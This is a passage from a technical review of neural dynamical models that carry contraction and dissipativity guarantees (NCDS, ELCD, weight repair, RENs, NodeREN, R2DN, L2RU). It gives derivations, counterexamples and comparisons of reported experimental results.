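The stated guarantee that the model contracts for all weights requires an extra condition. The function f obtained by integrating Ĵ has Jacobian Ĵ only if ∂Ĵᵢⱼ/∂xₖ = ∂Ĵᵢₖ/∂xⱼ, which a general network does not ensure when there are two or more state variables. For example, let Ĵ = −diag(1, 2 + sin x₁), with x₀ = 0 and f(x₀) = 0. At the state (0, 8), the Jacobian of f is [−1, 0; −4, −2], whose one-sided Lipschitz constant is +0.56, so some nearby trajectories separate there. Setting f = −∇V for a strongly convex network V would avoid the problem.

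A symmetric Jacobian is restrictive even when the guarantee holds. All its eigenvalues are real, so the model cannot represent a damped oscillation.

The experiments tested how well models reproduced handwritten curves from the LASA dataset, with two or four curves stacked to make four- or eight-dimensional problems. The error is the sum of the distances from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other. In two dimensions, NCDS had an error of 1.37, compared with 0.72 for Euclideanizing Flow, which guarantees only convergence to a point. In eight dimensions, NCDS had an error of 2.28, and the best of three other methods had 4.69. For a robot arm with seven joints, the errors were 1.18 and 2.63. Part of the advantage in eight dimensions may come from compression, because NCDS learned its dynamics there in a two-dimensional space. It also used compression in four dimensions, where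 its error was 0.98 and the best alternative's was 0.79.

Compression also limits the guarantee to the surface of states that the decoder can produce. If the robot starts off that surface, its movement onto it need not contract. Every evaluation of f also requires numerical integration, and Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues found that only adaptive step sizes were reliable, so the computing time varies, which is inconvenient for real-time control.

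Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, avoid the integral. Their model, ELCD, is

f(x) = A(x)(x − x*),  A = −Pₛ'Pₛ + Pₐ − Pₐ' − αI

where Pₛ and Pₐ are matrices that networks compute from x and x*, α is positive and x* is the equilibrium, which the user can choose or learn. The term Pₐ − Pₐ' is skew-symmetric and allows rotation. It drops out of (x − x*)'f(x), which is at most −α|x − x*|², so the distance to x* decays at least as fast as e^(−αt).

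This form cannot represent the matrix [−1, 4; 0, −1], a milder version of the earlier example, because distances to the equilibrium can grow temporarily under its dynamics. Jaffe and colleagues therefore train an invertible network together with the model to supply new coordinates.

The table gives their mean errors over ten runs. Their measure averages the distances instead of summing them, so these errors are not comparable with the NCDS scores above.

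| Task | States | Manek–Kolter | Euclideanizing Flow | NCDS | ELCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten curves | 2 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Handwritten curves | 4 | 2.49 | 2.24 | 2.19 | 0.80 |
| Handwritten curves | 8 | 5.26 | 2.66 | 5.04 | 1.52 |
| Two-link pendulum | 4 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 1.35 | 0.03 |
| Four-link pendulum | 8 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 2.88 | 0.14 |
| Eight-link pendulum | 16 | 1.86 | 0.45 | 1.65 | 0.44 |
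| Rosenbrock descent | 8 | failed | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.22 |
| Rosenbrock descent | 16 | failed | 3.57 | 3.68 | 2.57 |

ELCD had the lowest error on every task, although its lead on the eight-link pendulum is well within the variation between runs. The predictions started from the initial states of the training trajectories, so the table measures how well the models reproduce known movements, not how well they predict new ones. The error measure ignores timing, so a model that follows the right path at the wrong speed would have zero error. The baselines also don't include an unconstrained network, so the results don't show how much the guarantee reduces accuracy, if at all.

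Jaffe and colleagues describe ELCD as globally contracting, but their proof shows only that a contraction metric exists on any closed, bounded set around x*. Davydov and Bullo note that any system with an exponentially stable equilibrium contracts in some metric inside the region of attraction, so proving that a metric exists adds little to proving exponential stability. The ε/c bound needs a known contraction rate and a known condition number, and ELCD gives neither for the distance between two arbitrary trajectories.

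### What contraction rules out

Some plants cannot contract in any metric that covers all their states. A contracting system has at most one equilibrium, because two equilibria would stay the same distance apart forever. This rules out the buckled beam, the Duffing oscillator and the damped pendulum, whose upright position is a second equilibrium. A contracting system without a time-varying input also cannot have a limit cycle, because two states on the cycle would return to their original distance after every period. Chaotic systems cannot contract either, because their nearby trajectories separate. A contracting system can still oscillate under a periodic input, and it then has exactly one periodic response, which all trajectories approach.

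These restrictions still apply in learned coordinates. A smooth invertible map can remove temporary growth, as in the linear example, but it preserves the number of equilibria and any cycles. If the map stretches some regions much more than others, its large condition number also makes the error bound large.

Another option is to require contraction only in part of the state space. The system dx/dt = −x + x³ has the region of attraction |x| < 1, but its slope −1 + 3x² is negative only for |x| < 0.577. In the coordinate z = x/√(1 − x²), the system becomes dz/dt = −z, which contracts at rate 1 throughout the region. However, the stretching factor dz/dx is 12 at x = 0.9 and 356 at x = 0.99, and it grows without limit as |x| approaches 1. No finite error bound can cover the whole region, because near the boundary even a tiny model error can push the state across it.

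A contraction proof that covers only part of the state space also has to show that trajectories stay in that part. *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis* (2025) assumes that there is a set that trajectories never leave, then derives conditions on a neural ODE's weights that make it contract there. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) also starts from such a set. It learns a metric of the form M(x) = μI + R(x)'R(x), where μ is a positive constant and R is a network. Training includes a search for counterexamples, and a verifier then checks the result. If a plant has several equilibria, each needs its own set and metric, and the proofs do not cover the boundaries between the regions of attraction.

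Jaffe and colleagues suggest weaker notions of contraction as future extensions. Transverse contraction requires trajectories to approach the same orbit but lets them keep different positions along it, which permits a limit cycle. A model with this property could reproduce the shape of an oscillation indefinitely while its phase drifted steadily from the plant's. k-contraction requires k-dimensional volumes to shrink instead of distances. For k = 2, a system without time-varying inputs can have several equilibria, and every bounded trajectory converges to one of them. But shrinking areas do not limit the distance between two trajectories, so the ε/c bound no longer applies.

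## Repairing a trained network by changing its weights

The slope constraints used to bound a network's Lipschitz constant can also help prove that a neural ODE is dissipative. If a trained network fails this dissipativity test, a program can search for the smallest change to its weights that makes it pass, so training itself needs no constraint.

This two-stage approach comes from passive circuit modelling, and the earlier repair of the circuit model is an example. Engineers often prefer it because a constraint imposed during the fit can bias the model. Sivaranjani and colleagues add that the errors from this bias may lie at different frequencies from the errors caused by noise. If the fit comes first, the second stage compares two models and does not have to deal with noise. The repaired model still differs from the best fit, but the engineer can choose how to measure the difference and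 which parameters to change. Engineers usually change B or C and leave the matrix A alone, because the eigenvalues of A determine the natural frequencies and decay rates.

For linear models, we can also find where the repair is needed. One family of methods builds a matrix from A, B, C and D whose purely imaginary eigenvalues give the frequencies at which passivity fails. These methods then use a first-order formula for how the eigenvalues move with C to find a small change in C that removes the violations. A nonlinear network has no such list of frequencies, so its repair has to rely on a condition that covers all states at once.

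### Fit, repair and refit

In *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2023) apply the two-stage idea to neural ODEs. They assume that the sensors measure the whole state, so y = x, and combine state and input into one vector z = (x, u). The model is dz/dt = f(z), where f is a feedforward network.

The procedure starts with ordinary neural ODE training, which produces weights W̄ᵢ and biases for each layer i. The repair then minimises

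Σ ‖Wᵢ − W̄ᵢ‖²

over all weights Wᵢ that satisfy a matrix inequality. For one hidden layer with slopes between 0 and 1 and a linear output layer, the inequality is

[ Π, −½λ₁W₁', 0 ; −½λ₁W₁, λ₁I + λ₂W₂'W₂, −λ₂W₂' ; 0, −λ₂W₂, N + λ₂I ] ⪰ 0

Here Π = [Q, S; S', R] contains the matrices of the supply rate, N is a negative definite matrix, and λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative multipliers, one per layer. Finally, the program freezes the repaired weights and retrains only the biases on new data, to recover accuracy lost in the repair.

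The last step is safe because the biases do not appear in the inequality. In an incremental condition, both runs pass through the same network. If z_a and z_b are the inputs to a layer in the two runs, the difference between the values that enter its activations is

(Wz_b + b) − (Wz_a + b) = W(z_b − z_a)

The slope limits of the activation do not depend on b either, so a proof that uses only these two facts holds for any biases. The biases would matter for ordinary dissipativity, which refers to an equilibrium, because they help determine where that equilibrium is.

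### The Duffing experiment

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on a simulated Duffing oscillator,

dq/dt = v,  dv/dt = −v − (1 + q²)q + u

The data consisted of 100 overlapping segments of 6,000 points each, cut from three simulated trajectories of 10,000 points each with random starting states and added Gaussian noise. The network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. A dummy input that is always zero made the input vector the same length as the state vector, so the network had 128 weights and 20 biases.

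The trained baseline followed a test trajectory closely, but Xu and Sivaranjani could not certify it as incrementally passive. The best passivity indices they obtained were −0.0837 and −0.1281, and passivity requires both to be at least zero. Failing to certify the baseline does not prove that it lacks the property, because the matrix inequality is only a sufficient condition. Proving that it does would require a counterexample, such as the constant voltage that extracts unlimited energy from the circuit model.

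They repaired the network with PENLAB, a solver for nonlinear problems with matrix inequalities. The weights changed by 1.44 in Euclidean norm, or a root mean square of about 0.13 per weight. Even this change made the simulated trajectory drift from the true one. After they retrained the biases on new trajectories, the model again matched the plant closely in their plots.

The network predicts du/dt as well as dx/dt, so the finished model has no free input. Xu and Sivaranjani chose this form to cover systems in which a fixed feedback law determines the input. But passivity is defined over every possible input, which limits what any certificate for this model could mean.

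### Why the printed condition cannot certify passivity

The more serious problem is the definition. Xu and Sivaranjani call a system incrementally dissipative if

Δy'QΔy + 2Δy'SΔu + Δu'RΔu ≥ 0

at every instant, for any two runs with output difference Δy and input difference Δu. The definition has no storage function. It therefore requires the supply rate itself never to be negative, whereas dissipativity allows it to be negative as long as the stored energy falls at least as fast.

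A moving mass with a force opposing its motion violates this definition. If one run has velocity 1 and force −1, and the second is at rest with no force, the supply rate for passivity is −1. The mass in the first run is slowing down and giving up stored energy, which a passive system is allowed to do.

The two runs can start from any states and inputs, so Δy and Δu can point in any direction. The definition therefore holds only if Π is positive semidefinite, and in that case it holds for every system, including dx/dt = x.

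Their Theorem 1 has the same restriction. Its proof uses the matrix inequality to show that Δz'ΠΔz ≥ 0 for every pair of network inputs. Since the inputs can be any vectors, Π must be positive semidefinite. For slopes between 0 and 1, this also follows directly from the inequality, because Π is its upper left block and every diagonal block of a positive semidefinite matrix is positive semidefinite.

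For passivity, Π = [0, ½I; ½I, 0], which is indefinite. Π is also indefinite for a gain bound, because Q is negative and R is positive. None of the properties that the paper lists as applications can meet the condition.

The reported solution, S = ½I with Q and R both about −0.00001 I, cannot satisfy the printed inequality for any weights, because the quadratic form is about −1 when Δy = (1, 0) and Δu = (−1, 0). The baseline's indices have a similar problem. If they are the coefficients ε and δ of strict passivity, then Q = 0.0837 I and R = 0.1281 I, or the reverse. A positive semidefinite Π would require their product to be at least 1/4, but it is about 0.01. The program may have solved a different condition, or the solver may have returned a point that violates the printed one. In either case, the experiment does not show that the repaired model is passive.

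*Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems* appeared in *IEEE Control Systems Letters* in 2023. The preprint's April 2024 revision still defines incremental dissipativity without a storage function, and there appears to be no published correction. In later work, such as the 2025 survey by Sivaranjani, Xu and colleagues, both researchers use the standard definition with a storage function.

### The oscillator is not incrementally passive

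A correct condition would have run into another difficulty, because the Duffing oscillator is passive from force to velocity but not incrementally passive. An experiment with two copies of the oscillator shows this. Holding a copy at position q takes a force of q + q³. If the copies move one at a time, slowly enough for friction and inertia to be negligible, the supplied energy is the integral of (u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂).

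| Move | Position of the other copy | Energy supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 from 1 to 2 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Copy 2 from 0 to 1 | 2 | −9.25 |
| Copy 1 from 2 to 1 | 1 | −3.25 |
| Copy 2 from 1 to 0 | 1 | 1.25 |

Both copies end where they started, but the total is −6. Repeating the cycle extracts unlimited incremental energy, which would be impossible if a storage function existed. With a linear spring, the total would be zero.

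If the output is position instead of velocity, even ordinary passivity fails, as it does for a linear spring. Xu and Sivaranjani describe the oscillator as incrementally dissipative, which may be true for other supply rates, such as a gain bound on a limited region. But a repair that imposed incremental passivity would make the model match the plant less closely.

### A condition with a storage function

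The following scalar model shows how a slope constraint can prove incremental passivity:

dx/dt = −2x + φ(x) + u,  y = x

Let the slope of φ lie between 0 and 1, and take V = Δx²/2 as storage. Then

dV/dt = Δx(−2Δx + Δφ + Δu) = −2Δx² + ΔxΔφ + ΔuΔy

The slope limits ensure that ΔxΔφ is at most Δx², so

dV/dt ≤ ΔuΔy − Δy²

The model is incrementally passive, with excess dissipation Δy². It would not meet the 2023 definition, because ΔuΔy is negative when Δx = 1 and Δu = −1.

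For a model with more states and units,

dx/dt = Ax + B₁φ(Wx + b) + B₂u

the same argument uses V = Δx'PΔx and one multiplier tᵢ per unit. The model is incrementally dissipative with supply rate w if

2Δx'P(AΔx + B₁Δφ + B₂Δu) − w(Δu, Δy) + 2 Σ tᵢΔφᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δφᵢ) ≤ 0

for all Δx, Δφ and Δu, where Δz = WΔx. In the scalar model with w = ΔuΔy − Δy², P = ½ and t = ½ turn the left side into −(Δx − Δφ)², which is never positive. The biases still cancel, so they can still be retrained after a repair.

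Suppose that training produces dx/dt = −2x + 2.1 tanh(x) + u. Near the origin the velocity has slope +0.1, so nearby runs separate and the model is not incrementally passive. Reducing the network's output weight from 2.1 to 2 is the smallest change to that weight that makes the model incrementally passive. This lowers the velocity at x = 1 by 0.076. Adding an output bias of 0.076 cancels this change at x = 1 but leaves errors of 0.030 at x = 0.5 and −0.014 at x = 1.5. Biases can shift each unit's contribution, but they cannot restore the slope that the repair removed.

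### Why a plain network needs a linear term

Adding a storage function would not make the method work for a plain ReLU network dz/dt = f(z). A condition that ignores the biases has to guarantee passivity for every choice of biases. However, sufficiently negative first-layer biases switch off every unit throughout any given bounded region, and the output biases can then set the velocity to zero. Two trajectories in that region then stay still. If their outputs differ by Δy = 1 and their inputs by Δu = −1, the passivity supply rate remains at −1. Passivity would require the stored energy to keep falling, but it stays constant because the states don't change.

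This motionless network is not incrementally passive, whatever the storage function, yet it can have the same weights as any other plain ReLU network. A test based only on weights must therefore reject them all. For example, it must reject

dx/dt = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u)

even though the right side equals −x + u, which is incrementally passive for y = x. Tanh networks have the same problem, because large biases make their units almost constant. So do gain bounds, since two motionless runs with the same input but different outputs violate them too.

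The scalar model avoids this because −2x and u enter outside the network. Even if φ is flat, the distance between two runs under the same input still shrinks. The form −γx + φ(x) used for contraction has the same advantage. A two-stage method for neural ODEs therefore needs suitable linear terms in the model before training begins.

### Finding and measuring the smallest change

In the circuit repair, only C and the storage matrix P were unknown, and the inequality was linear in both, so a solver could find the smallest change with certainty. In a network, the inequality contains products of unknowns such as λ₁W₁ and λ₂W₂'W₂, so the problem is no longer convex.

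The scalar model shows that the weights passing the test need not form a convex set. With two weights, dx/dt = −2x + wφ(vx) + u passes for positive w and v if wv is at most 2. The pairs (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both pass, but their average, (5.05, 5.05), has a product of 25.5 and fails. A solver that improves the weights step by step may therefore stop at a repair that is not the smallest, and the Duffing figure of 1.44 is not guaranteed to be minimal. For the one-layer model with a storage function, the inequality is linear in the weights if P and the multipliers are fixed, and linear in P and the multipliers if C is fixed. A program can alternate between these two convex problems, but the result may depend on where it starts.

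The size of the weight change is also a poor measure of its effect. For example, 0.1 ReLU(10x) and ReLU(x) are the same function, but adding 0.1 to the outer weight doubles the slope of the first and raises that of the second by only 10%. In the circuit example, the frequency response showed what the repair had changed. To see this for a network, an engineer has to simulate trajectories or compare the vector fields over the relevant states. Minimising the difference between vector fields at sampled states would be a more meaningful objective, but it would take more computation.

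The optimization problem grows quickly with the size of the network. The Duffing problem has 128 weights and an inequality with 24 rows. With ten states, one input and two hidden layers of 200 units, the problem would have 44,400 weights and 422 rows. A solver that stores all second derivatives with respect to the weights would need about 16 gigabytes for them alone. Xu and Sivaranjani suggest adjusting the weights in smaller groups as future work.

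### What later work changed

*Learning Neural Koopman Operators with Dissipativity Guarantees* (Xu, Sivaranjani and Gupta, 2025) keeps the two stages but changes the model. A network first maps the state to new coordinates, in which the dynamics are linear and discrete in time. The repair adjusts only the linear matrices. Treating the products PA and PB as unknowns, where P is the matrix of the storage function, makes the dissipativity inequality linear. This avoids the problem of local solutions, but the objective now measures changes in PA and PB instead of A and B. On a Duffing oscillator with a different output, the largest change to any of the four matrices was 0.0030, in B.

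Xu and colleagues also point out that even a correct guarantee for the model does not by itself apply to the plant. They list the 2023 method among those with this limitation but do not discuss its missing storage function.

*Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (Luong and Moon, 2026) makes the repair unnecessary. Its network predicts the next state, and at every training step explicit formulas set some of the weights so that an incremental inequality holds with storage Δx'PΔx, where Δx is the difference between the states of two runs. A plain network is less of a problem in discrete time because, if all its units are flat, it sends both runs to the same next state, and their difference disappears instead of persisting.

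The table compares the model's mean prediction errors with those of an unconstrained network on a mass-spring-damper system and two robot arms. It covers the smaller training set with noise and the larger one without.

| System | 100 samples, noisy: plain | 100 samples, noisy: dissipative | 200 samples, no noise: plain | 200 samples, no noise: dissipative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, spring and damper | 0.389 | 0.143 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
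| Two-joint arm | 0.328 | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.110 |
| Three-joint arm | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.024 | 0.058 |

The constraint more than halved the error when the training data were scarce and noisy, but increased it when they were more plentiful and cleaner, more than doubling it for the three-joint arm. This fits the argument for two stages, although the comparison does not include a repaired network. All three systems are linear, because the arms have constant inertia, damping and stiffness matrices. The tests therefore do not show how well the method works on a plant like the Duffing oscillator, which is passive but not incrementally passive.

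Training on the mass-spring-damper system took 492 seconds, compared with 403 seconds for the plain network and 6.3 hours for the dissipative neural ODE of Okamoto and Kojima, which also had a larger error (0.108). The computation per training step grows with the cube of the total number of hidden units, so this speed advantage may shrink for large networks.

Xu and Sivaranjani justified their repair stage by saying that no known technique could impose dissipativity on a neural network during training. But in the same year, *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues, 2023) described a family of neural ODEs that are dissipative for every value of their trainable parameters, so ordinary gradient descent can train them without a repair.

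## Weight parameterisations that satisfy the condition for every parameter value

Martinelli and colleagues train a set of auxiliary matrices instead of the weights, and fixed formulas turn these matrices into weights that give the model the required property. An engineer can therefore stop training at any point without losing the guarantee.

### The linear case

For a linear model dx/dt = Ax, one such formula is

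A = −X'X − εI + Y − Y'

where X and Y are arbitrary square matrices and ε is a small positive constant. If Δx is the difference between two trajectories, then

d|Δx|²/dt = 2Δx'AΔx = −2|XΔx|² − 2ε|Δx|²

The skew-symmetric part Y − Y' cancels, as J does in a port-Hamiltonian model. The distance between the trajectories therefore shrinks at a rate of at least ε for any X and Y.

For example, let X = [1, 2; 0, 1], Y = [0, 3; 0, 0] and ε = 0.1. Then X'X = [1, 2; 2, 5] and Y − Y' = [0, 3; −3, 0], which gives

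A = [−1.1, 1; −5, −5.1]

The one-sided Lipschitz constant is −0.27, so distances shrink at a rate of at least 0.27 from the start. The eigenvalues are −3.1 ± i, so the long-run decay is much faster.

Training the entries of A directly would be harder, because stable matrices do not form a convex set. For example, [−1, 10; 0, −1] and [−1, 0; 10, −1] are both stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of +4.

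The formula cannot produce either of these two matrices, or the mass, spring and damper, because it requires distances to shrink from the start in the ordinary Euclidean norm. A trainable weighted norm removes this restriction:

A = P⁻¹(−X'X − εI + Y − Y'),  P = Z'Z + εI

where Z is another free matrix. This version covers every stable matrix. With m = k = b = 1, the mass, spring and damper contracts at rate 0.5 in the norm given by P = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1].

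The term Y − Y' adds rotation without slowing the contraction, a property specific to the Euclidean norm. Kuang and Lin point out that the only linear maps that preserve the 1-norm or the ∞-norm are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. In their parameterisation, balancing the rotation in the example would require a decay term of at least 3.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, apply the same idea to nonlinear models in discrete time. A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, connects a linear system to a layer of activations:

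x(t+1) = Ax + B₁w + B₂u + b_x

w = φ(C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u + b_v)

y = C₂x + D₂₁w + D₂₂u + b_y

The vector w contains the units' outputs. It appears on both sides of the second equation, so the units can feed each other and the program has to solve for w. An ordinary deep network is a special case in which D₁₁ contains the weights from each layer to the next.

The equation for w can have several solutions or none. With a single ReLU unit, w = max(0, 2w + z) has two solutions for z = −1 and none for z = 1. A unique solution exists if 2T − TD₁₁ − D₁₁'T is positive definite for some diagonal matrix T with positive entries. For one unit, this means D₁₁ < 1.

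For contraction, Revay and colleagues require a storage function Δx'PΔx that falls at every step, and they account for the activations with one slope constraint per unit. The resulting condition contains the product A'PA, so it is not convex in A and P together. They remove the products by multiplying the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the activation equation by T, the matrix of multipliers. With F = EA, B = EB₁, C = TC₁ and D = TD₁₁, a sufficient condition is

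[ E + E' − P, −C', F' ; −C, 2T − D − D', B' ; F, B, P ] ≻ 0

where ≻ 0 means positive definite. The matrix P in this inequality is a new unknown, and the storage matrix becomes E'P⁻¹E.

Sivaranjani and colleagues call this a convex parameterisation, because the admissible unknowns form a convex set. Training with it still requires a solver that respects the matrix inequality. The direct parameterisation avoids the solver by starting from a matrix that is certain to be positive definite:

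H = X'X + εI

The program divides H into nine blocks and reads the weights from them. The bottom row gives F, B and P, and the block to the left of the centre gives −C. Setting E = ½(H₁₁ + P + Y − Y') makes the upper left block correct for any Y. The central block gives T and D. Inverting E and T then recovers the original weights.

With one state and no activations, the construction reduces to A = 2H₁₂/(H₁₁ + H₂₂). A always lies between −1 and 1, which is the condition for stability in discrete time. The matrix X from the linear example, again with ε = 0.1, gives A = 4/6.2 ≈ 0.65.

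Contraction does not depend on the biases or the remaining weights, so gradient descent can train them directly. To also impose a supply rate in QSR form, the program first constructs a suitable D₂₂ and then adds terms to H. Random choices of X also give contracting models. Revay and colleagues use this to generate models with fixed internal dynamics, then fit only the output weights by least squares.

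They tested RENs on vibration measurements from an F-16 aircraft with a shaker mounted on one wing. The table shows the effect of bounding the incremental gain, which is the largest ratio of the difference between two outputs to the difference between the inputs that produced them. The middle column gives the largest gain that a gradient search found in the trained model. The error is a percentage of the size of the measured signal.

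| Guaranteed bound | Largest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| no prescribed bound | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The tightest bound almost doubled the error, probably because the aircraft's own gain near its resonances is higher than 10. The model with a bound of 10 reached a gain of 8.8, so the certificate was not very loose. In two unconstrained recurrent networks, small perturbations changed the outputs by 980 and 290 times the size of the perturbation. The more accurate of the two, an LSTM, had a slightly higher error than the RENs with loose bounds. An earlier contracting network without D₁₁, which connects the units to each other, had an error of 24%, so these connections improved the fit considerably.

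### NodeREN

Martinelli and colleagues' model, NodeREN, replaces x(t+1) by dx/dt and keeps the other equations. The discrete-time conditions do not carry over, but the new one is simpler because dV/dt contains no product of A with itself. The model contracts if

[ −A'P − PA, −C₁'T − PB₁ ; −TC₁ − B₁'P, 2T − TD₁₁ − D₁₁'T ] ≻ 0

The program again computes H = X'X + εI, which now has four blocks, and P = Z'Z + εI. With free matrices U and Y, it sets

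A = −½P⁻¹(H₁₁ + Y − Y'),  B₁ = −P⁻¹(H₁₂ + U),  C₁ = T⁻¹U'

The diagonal of H₂₂ gives T, and the entries below it give D₁₁. Substituting these weights turns the matrix in the condition into H, so the condition always holds.

The same X and ε as before, with one state, one unit, P = 1 and U = −1, give

dx/dt = −0.55x − φ(−0.392x + b)

If the slope of φ lies between 0 and 1, the slope of the right side lies between −0.55 and −0.16. Changing U alters the effect of the unit but never raises the slope above −0.16, and the bias b can take any value.

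A longer version of the inequality guarantees incremental dissipativity for a chosen Q, S and R, where Q must be negative semidefinite. Every model that satisfies it also contracts. Because the inequality is strict, a model built for passivity must have D₂₂ + D₂₂' positive definite, so its input affects its output immediately. The mass, spring and damper with velocity v as output has no direct path from the input u to v, so a NodeREN built for passivity cannot reproduce it exactly. It can come as close as desired by using the output v + du with a small positive d. For a gain bound, strictness only requires the designer to choose γ slightly above the true gain.

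The identification experiment used a damped pendulum of length 0.5 m. The training data came from 200 simulated three-second runs, with noisy measurements of angle and velocity at irregular times. A neural ODE can use such data without resampling because the solver can compute the state at any time. The contracting model had four states, five units and about 150 trainable parameters. Two of the states were extra ones that start at zero. They make the model more flexible by giving trajectories room to pass each other, since trajectories of a differential equation cannot cross in the original two dimensions.

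Martinelli and colleagues then simulated the models for eight seconds. A NodeREN without the constraint became unstable after the three seconds covered by training, whereas the contracting model continued to follow the pendulum and its trajectories from perturbed starting states converged. Ten contracting models trained with different measurement times had test losses between 0.00037 and 0.0091. Noise with the stated variance of 0.01 per measurement would alone add about 0.02 to the loss, so the test data may have been free of noise, or 0.01 may have been the standard deviation. The comparison shows only one example of each type of model, so it does not show how often the unconstrained version fails.

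### What these models can represent

RENs include all stable linear systems, all feedforward networks, and linear systems with a static nonlinearity before or after them. NodeREN has the same structure in continuous time. Because both contract, neither can represent a plant with several equilibria or a limit cycle. They can also fail to represent plants that do contract, because the proofs use a quadratic storage function and have to hold for any biases.

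The storage function Δx'PΔx uses the same matrix P at every state. For linear systems this loses nothing. For the pendulum in the experiment, the effective stiffness is proportional to the cosine of the angle, and a single P has to work for all stiffnesses in the range. If a is the damping rate and k₁ and k₂ are the smallest and largest stiffness, such a P exists exactly when

√k₂ − √k₁ < a

Here k₂ = 19.6 and a = 3, so a single matrix covers swings of up to about 84° from the hanging position. With a tenth of the damping, one would cover only about 30°.

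Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a lightly damped pendulum under a periodic force can settle into different motions, as the Duffing oscillator can. But a matrix that varies with the state would cover more of the undriven pendulum's region of attraction. *On the incremental form of dissipativity* (2022) notes that most applications assume quadratic storage, even though the definition allows any non-negative function of the two states. *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) proves incremental dissipativity with a state-dependent matrix, but it analyses given systems and does not generate weights.

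The biases cause a separate loss. Consider

dx/dt = −1.5x + tanh(x + 5) + tanh(x − 5)

The two units are steep in different places, so the slope never exceeds about −0.5 and the model contracts. With both biases set to zero, the same weights give −1.5x + 2 tanh(x), whose slope at the origin is +0.5, so this model does not contract. The matrix inequality does not contain the biases and cannot distinguish the two models, so it must exclude both. A different arrangement of units may still approximate the first model. Revay and colleagues add that a designer who needs only bounded signals can use a richer set of multipliers, but these are not valid for comparing two trajectories.

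### The cost of the implicit layer

If D₁₁ is a full matrix, the program has to find w by iteration at every time step and, during training, solve another linear system to compute the gradient. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, each unit depends only on earlier ones, so the program can calculate them in order. NodeREN requires this triangular form. In the F-16 experiment without a prescribed gain bound, the triangular version had an error of 16.2%, compared with 16.8% for the full version.

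Calculating units one after another is still slow on a graphics processor, which is fast only when it does many calculations at once. A neural ODE repeats the sequence at every evaluation of the vector field, and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver needs four evaluations per step. The auxiliary matrices also use memory. For the F-16 model with 75 states and 150 units, X alone has 300² = 90,000 entries.

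*R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes the implicit layer by setting D₁₁ to zero. To keep the model flexible, it replaces the single layer of activations with a deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The whole model contracts if the linear part, from the network's output back to its input, has a gain below 1, because any disturbance then shrinks each time it goes round the loop. The reasoning resembles that for −γx + φ(x), where the decay has to outweigh the network.

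This condition does not account for the sign of the network's response, so dx/dt = −x − 5 tanh(x) fails it as written, although the tanh term helps the model contract. The same equation meets the condition when its right side is rewritten as −3.5x + (2.5x − 5 tanh(x)), because the bracket has a Lipschitz constant of 2.5, less than the decay rate of 3.5. Barbara and colleagues make a similar argument for their model. Training can find such a form because it adjusts both the linear part and the network.

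On an RTX 5090 graphics processor, R2DN took 12.6 microseconds per time step for the F-16 model, compared with 283 for a REN of similar size. Across five tasks, it was 14.5 to 45.7 times as fast. R2DN was slightly less accurate on the F-16 data and on one of two image classification tasks, but better at estimating the state of a reaction-diffusion equation. The RENs in this comparison were triangular, a form that runs more efficiently on a CPU, so R2DN's speed advantage would probably be smaller on a CPU.

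The faster model offers fewer guarantees because Barbara and colleagues give formulas only for contraction and for a bound on the incremental gain, leaving passivity and other supply rates to future work. Their gain-bounded version sets D₂₂ to zero, which may limit accuracy when the bound is tight. Their experiments test only the contracting version. The number of trainable parameters still grows with the square of the number of states, and they suggest reducing it by using low-rank matrices or many small linear systems in parallel. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) instead reduces the number of states in an existing REN while keeping its guarantees.

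*L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) keeps all the memory in linear systems. Each layer passes its input through a linear system and a static network, then adds the original input to the result. Because the recurrent part is linear, a graphics processor can calculate many time steps in parallel. For linear systems with equal numbers of states, inputs and outputs, the paper's formulas cover almost every system that satisfies a given gain bound, including those with gains arbitrarily close to the bound. Computing the weights takes on the order of n³ operations for n states.

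The bound for the complete model is much looser. If a layer's linear system has gain γ and its static network has Lipschitz constant ζ, the layer's gain is at most 1 + ζγ, and the bounds of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with ζγ = 0.1 give a bound of 2.6, even if their contributions partly cancel. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) reduces the computation needed for simulation by making A diagonal with complex entries. This also lets the designer start training with eigenvalues close to the unit circle, so that the model retains information from long inputs.

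### A dissipative network in discrete time

Luong and Moon construct the weights of their dissipative network much as Revay and colleagues do. The network is feedforward, with L layers of q units and an output matrix that maps the last layer to the next state. After the user chooses Q, S and R, the program builds a matrix H from free parameters and extracts the storage matrix P and the first layer's weights from it.

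Only the first layer receives the state, so most of the block of H that links states to units should be zero. The program changes this block to the required pattern and compensates by adding ε₁I to the diagonal, where ε₁ is at least the spectral norm of the change. It then gives all the units the same multiplier, chosen large enough for the inequality to hold. Both steps are simple but conservative. For passivity, the strict inequality again requires a direct path from input to output. *Data-driven discrete-time deep recurrent neural network-based modeling for dissipative systems* (2026) develops a similar condition for a network in which every layer has its own memory.

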